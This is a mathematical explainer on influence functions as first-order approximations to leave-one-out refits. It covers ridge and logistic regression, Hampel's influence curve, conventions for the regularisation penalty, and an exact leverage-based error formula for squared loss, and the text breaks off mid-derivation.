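# Influence functions as an approximation to leave-one-out retraining: how the error depends on training-set size and regularisation

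## What is being approximated, and why not simply retrain?

An influence function predicts how a fitted model would change if one data point were removed from the training set or added to it, without refitting the model. Frank Hampel set out the idea in 1974 in robust statistics, the study of how much a few unusual observations can change an estimate. Jaeckel had described much the same quantity in 1972 as the "infinitesimal jackknife". *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) made the idea widely known in machine learning as a way to trace a model's prediction back to the training examples behind it.

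An influence function approximates the result of refitting the same model to slightly different data. The approximation is first-order: it assumes that the fitted parameters change linearly with the weight on a data point. The relationship is usually nonlinear, so the prediction has some error. The size of that error depends on the number of training points, the number of parameters and the strength of the regularisation penalty that shrinks those parameters.

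### The fit

A training set holds $n$ points. Point $i$ consists of a list of features $x_i$ and an outcome $y_i$ that the model should predict. The model has $d$ adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on point $i$ at those parameters. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the parameters that make the total loss on the training data as small as possible, usually with a penalty added:

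$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta F(\theta), \qquad F(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The last term is the L2 penalty. It is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters and pulls them towards zero, more strongly when $\lambda$ is larger.

Two models of this kind are simple enough to work through by hand. The first, ridge regression, predicts a number, $x_i^\top\theta$, and has the squared loss $\ell_i(\theta) = \tfrac12 (y_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2$. If the features are stacked into a matrix $X$ and the outcomes into a vector $y$, the solution is $\hat\theta = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) explains that inverting $X^\top X$ is impossible or unstable when it has eigenvalues at or near zero, and that the penalty fixes this by raising every eigenvalue by $\lambda$.

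Logistic regression predicts one of two classes, $y_i = 1$ or $y_i = -1$, with the loss $\ell_i(\theta) = \log(1 + \exp(-y_i x_i^\top\theta))$. The loss is close to zero when the model is confidently right and grows roughly linearly when it is confidently wrong. There is no formula for the minimum, so a computer has to search for it step by step. If a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, there is no minimum, because scaling the parameters up always lowers the loss, and some coefficients grow without limit. Hastie notes that a small ridge penalty also prevents this.

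### Slope and curvature

The gradient of a function is the vector of its first derivatives, its slope in each parameter. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of $\ell_i$ at the fitted parameters. At a minimum the whole objective has zero slope, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^n g_i + \lambda\hat\theta = 0 .$$

At $\hat\theta$, the gradients of the training losses and the penalty sum to zero. Removing point $i$ takes away its gradient $g_i$, so the remaining gradients sum to exactly $-g_i$.

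How far the parameters then move depends on the curvature of the objective. The Hessian is the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives, and for the penalised objective it is $H = \sum_i \nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta) + \lambda I$. The curvature along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top H v$. In ridge regression $H = X^\top X + \lambda I$, which does not depend on the parameters. In logistic regression point $i$ contributes $\sigma(x_i^\top\theta)\,\sigma(-x_i^\top\theta)\,x_i x_i^\top$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The scalar factor is largest, at $1/4$, when the predicted probability is $1/2$, and it approaches zero as that probability approaches 0 or 1. The curvature of the logistic objective therefore changes as the parameters move.

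A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph:

$$f(t\theta + (1-t)\theta') \le t f(\theta) + (1-t) f(\theta') \quad \text{for } 0<t<1 .$$

For a function with second derivatives, this means that no direction has negative curvature. Strong convexity requires the curvature to be at least some fixed $\mu > 0$ in every direction and at every $\theta$, written $\nabla^2 f(\theta) \succeq \mu I$. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove that $f$ is $\mu$-strongly convex exactly when $f$ minus $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ is convex. Adding an L2 penalty to any convex loss therefore makes the objective $\lambda$-strongly convex. A continuous strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser, so "the refitted model" is uniquely defined.

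Without the penalty, that guarantee may not hold. Least squares is strongly convex only if the columns of $X$ are linearly independent, which cannot happen when there are more parameters than points. Unpenalised logistic regression is at best strictly convex, with curvature that is positive everywhere but can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Approximate Cross-validation* (Wilson, Kasy and Mackey, 2020) therefore covers unpenalised logistic regression only on a bounded region of parameters, while its results for the ridge-penalised version need no such restriction.

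### Taking one point out, or putting one in

The leave-one-out refit drops point $i$ and minimises again. The added-point refit includes a new point with loss $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and minimises again:

$$\hat\theta_{-i} = \arg\min_\theta \big[F(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta)\big], \qquad \hat\theta_{+} = \arg\min_\theta \big[F(\theta) + \ell_{\text{new}}(\theta)\big].$$

In both cases $\lambda$ keeps its value. That needs saying because many papers average the losses instead of adding them up. Dividing the whole objective by $n$ leaves its minimum where it was, so

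$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lambda}{n},$$

describes the same fit. The symbols do not help the reader here. Where Hastie has $X^\top X + \lambda I$, *Ridge Regression* (2019) has $X^\top X + n\lambda I$, and the second $\lambda$ is what the formula above calls $\gamma$.

The choice between $\gamma$ and $\lambda = n\gamma$ changes which models count as strongly regularised. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) fitted logistic regressions to six datasets and chose each penalty by cross-validation. The chosen $\gamma$ was 0.022 for Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, and 0.0001 for MultiNLI, a language dataset of 392,702 examples. These values differ by a factor of 220, but both give a $\lambda$ between 39 and 40, which is strong regularisation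 for 1,800 examples and very weak regularisation for 392,702.

When the loss is averaged, the leave-one-out refit also depends on whether the divisor changes after a point is removed. Wilson and colleagues keep dividing by $n$, which matches the definition above. Dividing by $n-1$ at a fixed $\gamma$ would lower $\lambda$ from $n\gamma$ to $(n-1)\gamma$ and give a slightly different refit. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each point's loss, so in their notation, read literally, removing a point also removes one $n$-th of the penalty.

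### What people want the refits for

The best-known use is leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. The average training loss is too optimistic for this purpose, because every point helped to choose the parameters that then predict it. Cross-validation tests each point on a model fitted without it. In the notation of this section, the estimate that Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out...*, set out to approximate is

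$$\text{LOO}(\lambda) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\hat\theta_{-i}) .$$

Analysts typically compute it for a range of penalties and keep the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest value.

Refits can also show which training examples a model relies on. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, after removing most of the children who had not been readmitted. Four children remained in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Estimating each training patient's effect on one of the wrong predictions exposed the problem, because the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The coefficients did not expose it, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the indicator for being a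 child.

Influence estimates can also help find mislabelled data. In another experiment, Koh and Liang took 4,147 training emails from a spam dataset, flipped the labels of a random tenth, and simulated a reviewer who checks emails one at a time and corrects the wrong labels. They ranked the emails by the influence estimate of how much the loss on each email would rise if it were removed from the training set. Following this ranking repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest training losses or picking emails at random.

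*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) adds two newer uses, data valuation and machine unlearning. Data valuation values each contributor's data by its effect on the model. Machine unlearning tries to delete a record from a trained model, aiming for the model that training without the record would have produced.

Refitting with a point added, rather than removed, shows how a new observation would change the fit. Removing a point and adding an altered version of it models a correction. Koh and Liang used influence estimates of such replacements to attack an image classifier. They altered a single training image out of 1,800, too slightly for the eye to notice, and flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test images that the classifier had got right.

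### What the refits cost

Refitting the model answers each of these questions exactly, and for a single point it is often the sensible choice. Leave-one-out cross-validation, however, requires $n$ refits for each value of $\lambda$. If one fit to MultiNLI took one second, one pass of cross-validation would take four and a half days, and comparing ten penalties would take a month and a half. Koh and colleagues left MultiNLI out of their main experiments because repeated retraining took too much computation, even though their design needed only 1,700 refits per dataset.

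Starting each refit from $\hat\theta$ instead of from scratch shortens it but doesn't reduce the number of refits. Koh and Liang did this for a small neural network and still ran 30,000 training steps for each point they removed.

Instead of refitting the model for each left-out point, the influence function method computes and factors the Hessian once, then reuses it for every point. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) compares the time taken by the two approaches on a model of gene activity in mice with about 39,000 parameters. The original fit took about 42 seconds and the Hessian took about 360 seconds, which depended on most of its entries being zero. Each prediction was then nearly instantaneous. Refitting took about as long as computing the Hessian for the simplest version of the model with few points to leave out, and up to ten times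 longer as the model's complexity and the number of points increased.

Ridge regression doesn't require retraining. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an exact formula for every leave-one-out refit in terms of the original fit and each point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the curvature in its own direction the point supplies. According to *Bayes beats Cross Validation* (2023), computing all $n$ leave-one-out errors this way takes time of the same order as a single fit. Ridge therefore needs no approximation, but it is useful for studying one because the exact answer is available for comparison.

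### How large an error is large?

Let $\tilde\theta$ be any prediction of $\hat\theta_{-i}$. Its absolute error is the distance $\|\tilde\theta - \hat\theta_{-i}\|$. Its relative error is that distance divided by $\|\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta\|$, the size of the actual change in the parameters.

An average, the simplest fitted model, shows why relative error matters. Suppose 101 numbers have a mean of 10. If we remove one that equals 20, the mean drops by 0.1 to 9.9. A prediction of 9.901 has an absolute error of 0.001 and a relative error of 1% of that change, while a prediction of no change has an absolute error of 0.1 and a relative error of 100%. If we instead start with 10,001 numbers with a mean of 10 and remove a 20, the mean drops by only 0.001. Predicting no change now has an absolute error of 0.001, the same as the good prediction in the first case, but its relative error is still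 100%.

The same thing happens in any well-behaved model. Once point $i$ is gone, the remaining objective has slope $-g_i$ at the old parameters and slope zero at the new ones. If that objective is $\mu$-strongly convex, its slope has to change by at least $\mu$ for each unit of distance, and therefore

$$\|\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta\| \le \frac{\|g_i\|}{\mu} .$$

Curvature adds up over the training points, so $\mu$ usually grows in proportion to $n$, while the gradient of one point stays about the same size. Removing one point therefore moves the fit by order $1/n$. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) gives a matching result for predictions. If every point's loss has slope at most 1 and curvature at least $\gamma$, on parameters of length at most 1, then swapping one training point changes the loss on any test point by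 at most $4/(\gamma n)$.

The "well-behaved" condition matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that where the objective is nearly flat, a small change in one term can move the minimiser a long way. If $\lambda$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, and the data add no curvature in some direction, then $\mu$ never rises above $\lambda$ and the bound does not shrink. Giordano and colleagues also point out that the largest gradient in a growing dataset is rarely bounded, even when the model is just the mean of normally distributed numbers, though in that example it grows so slowly that the $1/n$ rate nearly holds.

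Predicting no change already gives an absolute error of order $1/n$, so an approximation is useful only if, as $n$ grows, its error shrinks faster than the change from leaving out a point. For instance, an absolute error of order $1/n^2$ means a relative error of order $1/n$.

In cross-validation, for example, replacing every $\hat\theta_{-i}$ with $\hat\theta$ turns the leave-one-out estimate back into the average training loss, which it was meant to correct. Giordano and colleagues compared their approximation with exact leave-one-out cross-validation and the training error over 50 simulated datasets for logistic and Poisson regression, with 100 features each. The approximation was consistently lower than exact cross-validation, but the difference was small compared with the gap between either estimate and the training error.

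## What is Hampel's influence function, and how does it become a formula for a trained model?

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator, such as an average, as a function of a whole probability distribution rather than of a list of numbers, and studied the first derivative of that function.

Write $T(P)$ for the value that an estimator $T$ takes on a distribution $P$. A dataset counts as a distribution too: the empirical distribution $P_n$ puts probability $1/n$ on each of the $n$ points, and the mean of $P_n$ is the ordinary sample mean. Now take a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability away from $P$, evenly, and put it all on one point $z$. If $\delta_z$ is the distribution with all its probability at $z$, the result is the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\delta_z$. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate starts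 to move:

$$\text{IF}(z; T, P) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\delta_z\big) - T(P)}{\varepsilon} .$$

In robust statistics, the mixture represents contaminated data. If a typing error replaces one record in a hundred with the same wrong value $z$, then $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the estimate is off by roughly $0.01$ times the influence of $z$.

### The mean and the median

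If $P$ has mean $m$, the mixture has mean $(1-\varepsilon)m + \varepsilon z = m + \varepsilon(z - m)$, so the influence of $z$ on the mean is $z - m$. Because the mixture's mean is linear in $\varepsilon$, multiplying this derivative by $\varepsilon$ gives the exact change for a step of any size. The influence has no upper limit, because $z$ can be arbitrarily far from $m$.

For the median, suppose $P$ has a density $f$ that is positive at the median $m$, and that $z$ lies above $m$. Half of the mixture's probability must lie below the new median $t$. For small $\varepsilon$, $z$ is above $t$, so all of that half comes from $P$ and $(1-\varepsilon)\Pr(X \le t) = \tfrac12$. This gives $\Pr(X\le t) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$. Moving $t$ up from $m$ by a small distance adds about $f(m)$ times that distance in probability, so $t - m \approx \varepsilon/(2f(m))$. A point below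 $m$ moves the median down by the same amount, so the influence of $z$ is $\text{sign}(z-m)/(2f(m))$, which depends on which side of the median $z$ falls but not on how far away it is.

If 1% of a standard normal distribution is replaced with contamination at $z = 3$, the mean moves by 0.03 and the median moves by 0.0127, compared with a first-order prediction of 0.0125 for the median. If the contamination is at $z = 1000$, the mean moves by 10 and the median still moves by 0.0127.

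The influence function can also be used to calculate how precise an estimate is. Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens (2008) explain in *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* that in large samples the variance of an estimate is about $1/n$ times the average squared influence. For standard normal data, that average is 1 for the mean and 1.571 for the median, so the mean is more precise. For the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, the average is infinite for the mean and 2.47 for the median.

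On a finite dataset, however, the derivative of the median is useless for predicting the effect of removing a value. If the dataset consists of an odd number of distinct values, a tiny change in the weight of one of them leaves the median unchanged, so the derivative is zero and the first-order prediction is no change. But removing a value below the median moves the median up by half the gap to the next value, so the relative error is 100%, however large the dataset. A formula based on derivatives needs an estimate that responds smoothly to the weights.

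### The derivation for a fitted model

Models fitted by ERM with smooth losses do respond smoothly. Give every training point a weight $w_j$ and let the fit depend on all of them:

$$\hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{j=1}^n w_j\,\ell_j(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

When every weight is 1, the weighted fit is the original fit $\hat\theta$. Setting $w_i = 0$ and leaving the other weights at 1 gives the leave-one-out refit. To add a new point, we add a term for it and raise its weight from 0 to 1.

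At the minimum the slope of the weighted objective is zero:

$$\sum_{j=1}^n w_j \nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta(w)) + \lambda\hat\theta(w) = 0 .$$

This holds whatever the weights are, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $w_i$ changes, and its derivative in $w_i$ is zero too. The weight $w_i$ enters the equation in two ways. It multiplies the gradient of point $i$ directly, and it moves $\hat\theta(w)$, which changes the gradient of every point and of the penalty. Differentiating both gives

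$$\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta(w)) + \Big[\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\nabla^2\ell_j(\hat\theta(w)) + \lambda I\Big]\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_i} = 0 .$$

When all the weights are 1, the first term is $g_i$ and the bracket is the Hessian $H$. Solving for the derivative gives the formula:

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_i} = -H^{-1}g_i .$$

The calculation assumed that $\hat\theta(w)$ is differentiable. The implicit function theorem guarantees this if the left-hand side of the zero-slope equation is continuously differentiable and $H$ is invertible. For all weights close enough to 1, the equation then has exactly one solution near $\hat\theta$, and that solution is a differentiable function of the weights. Convex losses with $\lambda > 0$ always give an invertible $H$. The median does not meet these conditions because it minimises the total absolute distance to the data, a loss with a kink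 at every data point and no curvature in between.

The argument does not require the fitted parameters to minimise an objective. Giordano and colleagues start from a general weighted equation $\sum_j w_j g_j(\theta) = 0$, which also covers models fitted in several stages, where no single objective is minimised.

In ridge regression the formula becomes

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_i} = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_i\,(y_i - x_i^\top\hat\theta) .$$

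In ridge regression, a point's influence is proportional to its residual, the gap between outcome and prediction, so it is unbounded, as it is for the mean. In logistic regression, $y_i\,\sigma(-y_i x_i^\top\hat\theta)$ replaces the residual. The factor $\sigma(-y_i x_i^\top\hat\theta)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class, so it cannot exceed 1. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (Öllerer, Croux and Alfons, 2015) proves more generally that, in penalised regression, an extreme outcome $y$ has bounded influence only if the loss has a bounded slope. Even then, the influence is unbounded in the features $x$.

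### From a derivative to a removed point

The derivative describes an infinitesimal change in weight, but removing a point takes its weight all the way from 1 to 0. The influence estimate assumes that the slope at the start holds for the entire step:

$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta + H^{-1}g_i, \qquad \hat\theta_{+} \approx \hat\theta - H^{-1}g ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the new point's loss at $\hat\theta$. Geometrically, $\hat\theta(w)$ traces a curve as $w_i$ falls, and the estimate follows the tangent at $w_i = 1$ instead. The error is the distance between the tangent and the curve at $w_i = 0$.

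Hampel's mixture reaches the same endpoints. Start from $P_n$ and choose $\varepsilon = -1/(n-1)$, a negative amount of contamination. Every point's weight rises from $1/n$ to $1/(n-1)$, and point $i$ then loses exactly $1/(n-1)$, which leaves it with nothing. Choosing $\varepsilon = 1/(n+1)$ with a new point $z$ gives all $n+1$ points equal weight. Debruyne and colleagues use the first of these steps to write the leave-one-out refit as a Taylor series,

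$$T(P_{n,-i}) = T(P_n) - \frac{1}{n-1}\,\text{IF}_1 + \frac{1}{2(n-1)^2}\,\text{IF}_2 - \dots ,$$

where $P_{n,-i}$ is the dataset without point $i$ and $\text{IF}_k$ is the $k$-th derivative in $\varepsilon$, taken at point $i$. A first-order approximation cuts the series after $\text{IF}_1$. If $\text{IF}_2$ stays bounded as the dataset grows, the first omitted term is of order $1/n^2$, against an effect of order $1/n$.

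The tangent in $w_i$ and the tangent in $\varepsilon$ give slightly different predictions. Suppose we remove a number equal to 20 from the earlier example of 101 numbers with a mean of 10. With the loss $\tfrac12(x_i-\theta)^2$, the Hessian is 101 and the gradient is $10-20=-10$, so the tangent in $w_i$ predicts a new mean of $10 - 10/101 \approx 9.901$. Hampel's tangent in $\varepsilon$ predicts $10 - \tfrac{1}{100}(20-10) = 9.9$, which is the exact mean of the remaining 100 numbers. Changing $w_i$ or $\varepsilon$ traces the same path between the same two fits, but at different rates, and Hampel's prediction is exact here because the mean is linear in $\varepsilon$ but not in $w_i$. Without a penalty, the change Hampel's version predicts is always $n/(n-1)$ times the change predicted by the tangent in $w_i$. Koh and Liang add a multiple $\epsilon$ of one point's loss to the average loss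 without shrinking the other weights, so their step for a removal is $-1/n$ and their prediction matches the tangent in $w_i$.

The influence function also depends on the distribution at which the derivative is taken. Statisticians often want it for the unknown population that the data came from. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influence Diagnostics under Self-concordance*, prove that for a class of models that includes logistic regression, the influence computed from a sample converges to the population's, with a squared error that falls roughly as $1/n$. This error is separate from the error in predicting a refit, which involves only the data at hand.

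### Predictions and losses

Often the parameters are of less interest than a prediction or a loss. The chain rule extends the estimate to any smooth function $q$ of the parameters:

$$q(\hat\theta_{-i}) - q(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}g_i .$$

If $q$ is the loss on a test point with gradient $g_{\text{test}}$, the predicted change in $q$ from removing point $i$ is $g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i$. A positive value means that removing the point would raise the test loss. For the loss on the removed point itself, the predicted rise is $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$. This can't be negative when $H$ is positive definite, which is consistent with training loss underestimating the loss on new data. Koh and Liang ranked the spam emails by this quantity.

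In logistic regression, the predicted change in test loss is

$$y_{\text{test}}\,y_i\;\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}x_{\text{test}}^\top\hat\theta)\;\sigma(-y_i x_i^\top\hat\theta)\;x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x_i .$$

The two $\sigma$ factors make the influence larger when the model gets the training point or the test point wrong. The factor $H^{-1}$ accounts for the rest of the data. If few other points vary in the direction of $x_i$, they constrain the parameters less in that direction, so removing $x_i$ has a larger effect. Koh and Liang point out that without $H^{-1}$ the formula would make every training image with the test image's label look helpful, because pixel values are never negative and so $x_{\text{test}}^\top x_i$ is never negative either. In reality, many of these images are harmful.

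The formula is also convenient to compute. Solving $Hs = g_{\text{test}}$ once gives a vector $s$, and the effect of each training point on that test loss is then a single inner product, $s^\top g_i$. Iterative methods such as conjugate gradients can find $s$ without forming the full $d\times d$ matrix $H$. They use only products of $H$ with a vector, each of which takes time proportional to $nd$.

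The chain rule adds a second linear approximation. In the example with 101 numbers, suppose the test point is 15. Its loss is $\tfrac12(15-10)^2 = 12.5$, which rises by 0.505 after the actual refit. The chain rule predicts a rise of 0.495. Putting the predicted parameter, 9.901, into the loss gives a rise of 0.500, because this keeps the curvature of the loss and leaves only the error in the parameter.

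### Does the penalty change with the number of points?

In the derivation above, $\lambda$ kept its value when a point left or joined. Many papers fix $\gamma$ instead. They average the losses over however many points there are and leave the penalty alone, so the refit without point $i$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\ell_j(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The parameters now move for two reasons: a point is missing, and the penalty is slightly weaker relative to the summed losses.

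Hampel's derivative picks up both. Write the penalty as $\gamma\pi(\theta)$, with $\pi(\theta) = \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ for ridge. On the mixture, the objective is $(1-\varepsilon)\frac1n\sum_j\ell_j(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta) + \gamma\pi(\theta)$. As $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, the slope of this objective at $\hat\theta$ changes at the rate $\nabla\ell(z) - \frac1n\sum_j g_j$. Without a penalty the average gradient is zero and the second part disappears. With one, the average gradient equals $-\gamma\nabla\pi(\hat\theta)$, and the influence function is

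$$\text{IF}(z) = -\bar H^{-1}\big(\nabla\ell(z) + \gamma\nabla\pi(\hat\theta)\big), \qquad \bar H = H/n .$$

Debruyne and colleagues state this formula for kernel regression, a flexible method related to ridge regression. Öllerer and colleagues write the same extra term as the average gradient, which they subtract from the point's gradient. When a point is removed under the ridge penalty, this term changes the estimate from $\hat\theta + H^{-1}g_i$ to $\hat\theta + H^{-1}(g_i + \gamma\hat\theta)$, apart from the factor $n/(n-1)$.

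If $\lambda$ stays fixed, removing one training point changes the penalty coefficient in the averaged objective to $\lambda/(n-1)$, which is $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma$ in the mixture notation. This rescales the penalty by the same factor as the original losses, so the extra term cancels.

A small example shows how much this matters. We estimate a single parameter from 100 numbers with a mean of 10, using the loss $\tfrac12(x_i-\theta)^2$ and $\lambda = 100$, so $\gamma = 1$. The fit is $\hat\theta = 1000/200 = 5$, and the Hessian is 200. The table gives the change in $\hat\theta$ when one number is removed.

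| Number removed | Refit, $\lambda$ fixed | $H^{-1}g_i$ | Refit, $\gamma$ fixed | $H^{-1}(g_i+\gamma\hat\theta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.0754 | −0.0750 | −0.0505 | −0.0500 |
| 10 | −0.0251 | −0.0250 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.0101 | −0.0100 | +0.0152 | +0.0150 |

Each formula is accurate for its own refit and poor for the other. When $\gamma$ is kept fixed, $H^{-1}g_i$ overstates the change from removing the 20 by about half, and gives the wrong sign for removing the 7.

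More data does not necessarily make the mismatch smaller relative to the effect of the removed point. To first order, the refits with fixed $\lambda$ and fixed $\gamma$ differ by $\gamma H^{-1}\hat\theta$, whose length is at most $\|\hat\theta\|/n$ because the curvature is at least $\lambda = n\gamma$ in every direction. If $\gamma$ stays constant as the dataset grows, this difference is typically of order $1/n$, the same order as the effect of the point. With 10,000 numbers and $\gamma = 1$, removing a value of 20 moves the fit about 1.5 times as far under fixed $\lambda$ as under fixed $\gamma$. With the same 10,000 numbers and $\lambda = 100$, $\gamma$ is 0.01 and the two changes agree to about 1%.

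Readers can easily miss which refit a paper means. Koh and Liang count the penalty as part of each point's loss, so their gradient for a training point is $g_i + \gamma\hat\theta$, and their formula, taken literally, predicts the refit with $\gamma$ fixed. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, divides by $n-1$ and fixes $\gamma$, but the choice hardly matters there. Cui studies models with about as many parameters as data points, where removing one point moves the fit by order $1/\sqrt n$, and the difference between the refits is only of order $1/n$.

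Summing a piece of software's predicted parameter changes from removing each training point shows which convention it uses. The sum is zero if $\gamma$ is fixed, because the gradients minus their average sum to zero, and $-\lambda H^{-1}\hat\theta$ if $\lambda$ is fixed. When one point replaces another, the influence estimate is $\hat\theta - H^{-1}(g_{\text{new}} - g_i)$ under either convention, because the number of points stays the same and the extra terms cancel.

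### How the formula reached machine learning

Fisher and colleagues trace the idea to Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. Jaeckel (1972) reached the derivative through resampling in a Bell Laboratories memo, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*. The ordinary jackknife omits each observation in turn and uses the spread of the results to estimate the variance of an estimate. Jaeckel instead reduced each observation's weight slightly and took the limit as the reduction went to zero. For an estimate that solves $\sum_i w_i h(x_i,\theta) = 0$, he found that the derivative with respect to the weight of observation $k$ is $-h(x_k,\theta)/\sum_i w_i h'(x_i,\theta)$, where $h'$ is the derivative of $h$ with respect to $\theta$. This is $-H^{-1}g_k$ for a single parameter. Jaeckel assumed that multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the estimate unchanged, which is true of a penalised fit only if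 $\gamma$ stays fixed.

In 1977, R. Dennis Cook studied how far the coefficients of a linear regression move when one observation is deleted. This change has an exact formula in linear regression, but not in logistic regression. According to Cui, Daryl Pregibon's 1981 diagnostics for logistic regression belong to a line of work that reduces a point's weight infinitesimally instead of deleting it. The datasets were small. Koh and Liang cite a 1980 paper by Cook and Sanford Weisberg with 24 observations and 10 parameters, which was small enough for statisticians to calculate exact refits or study the error term closely.

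Influence functions were later extended to estimators with penalties. Öllerer and colleagues gave a general formula for penalties with two derivatives. They gave the lasso's influence function separately, because its penalty has a kink at zero, and described it as a limit case of smooth penalties. Avella-Medina (2017), in *Influence functions for penalized M-estimators*, made this kind of limit rigorous for penalties with kinks in general by defining the influence function as the limit of the influence functions of a sequence of approximating estimators.

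Koh and Liang's paper, published the same year, used the formula from Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book. Their own derivation starts from the Newton-step estimate and then drops the removed point's curvature. Their main additions were a way to compute $H^{-1}g$ for models with far too many parameters to invert $H$, and experiments on neural networks, where $H$ may not be positive definite.

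## How large is the error when the loss is a square?

For ridge regression, the influence estimate and the leave-one-out refit both have exact formulas, so their difference does too. The influence estimate always moves the parameters in the right direction but not far enough. The fraction by which it falls short depends on how unusual the removed point's features are, not on its outcome.

### The exact refit

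When point $i$ is removed, the influence estimate predicts that $\hat\theta$ changes by $-A^{-1}x_i e_i$, where $A = X^\top X + \lambda I$ is the Hessian and $e_i = y_i - x_i^\top\hat\theta$ is the point's residual.

The original fit satisfies $A\hat\theta = X^\top y$. Removing point $i$ with $\lambda$ held fixed takes $x_i x_i^\top$ off the matrix and $x_i y_i$ off the right-hand side:

$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)\,\hat\theta_{-i} = X^\top y - x_i y_i .$$

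Subtracting $(A - x_i x_i^\top)\hat\theta$ from both sides leaves

$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)(\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta) = -x_i e_i .$$

The influence estimate is the solution to the same equation with $A$ in place of $A - x_i x_i^\top$, so its only error comes from including the curvature of the removed point.

The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind:

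$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} + \frac{A^{-1}x_i x_i^\top A^{-1}}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i .$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by $A - x_i x_i^\top$ gives the identity matrix, which confirms it. Applied to $x_i$, the inverse gives $A^{-1}x_i\big(1 + \tfrac{h_i}{1-h_i}\big) = A^{-1}x_i/(1-h_i)$, and therefore

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta = -\frac{A^{-1}x_i e_i}{1-h_i} .$$

Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, proves the same formula for a ridge regression whose intercept carries no penalty. (Adding a point leads to a similar formula with $1+h$ in the denominator.)

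The influence estimate is thus $1-h_i$ times the true change, so its relative error is exactly $h_i$. The relative error is the same for the estimated change in any single coefficient or in the prediction at any test point, because these are linear in the parameters.

The mean is the special case in which every $x_i$ is 1, so $h_i = 1/(n+\lambda)$. For the 101 numbers with a mean of 10, this gives the relative error of about 1% found earlier. For the 100 numbers with $\lambda = 100$, it gives 0.5%, the relative gap between the predicted change of −0.0750 and the actual change of −0.0754.

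The Newton-step estimate is exact when the loss is a square. It uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining points, and, as Rubinstein and Hopkins note, Newton's method reaches the minimum of a quadratic function in one step.

### Leverage

The number $h_i$ is the leverage of point $i$, which is how much the fitted value at $x_i$ rises when the outcome $y_i$ rises by 1.

The leverage $h_i$ is also the fraction of the objective's curvature that point $i$ contributes along the direction its removal moves the parameters, $v = A^{-1}x_i$. The total curvature along $v$ is $v^\top A v = h_i$, and the point contributes $(x_i^\top v)^2 = h_i^2$ of it. Removing the point leaves a fraction $1-h_i$ of that curvature, so the same gradient moves the fit $1/(1-h_i)$ times as far as it would with the full curvature.

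When $\lambda > 0$, leverage is below 1 because the penalty adds curvature in every direction. Without a penalty, leverage can equal 1. The fit then passes exactly through the point, and the other points leave the parameters undetermined in one direction, so the leave-one-out refit has no unique solution.

The change from removing a point is proportional to its residual, so even a high-leverage point has no effect if it lies exactly on the surface fitted to the others. The outcomes affect the size of the change but not the relative error, so an analyst can calculate the relative error from the features and $\lambda$ before collecting any outcomes.

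Higher-order approximations reduce the error quickly if leverage is low. The exact factor expands as

$$\frac{1}{1-h_i} = 1 + h_i + h_i^2 + h_i^3 + \dots$$

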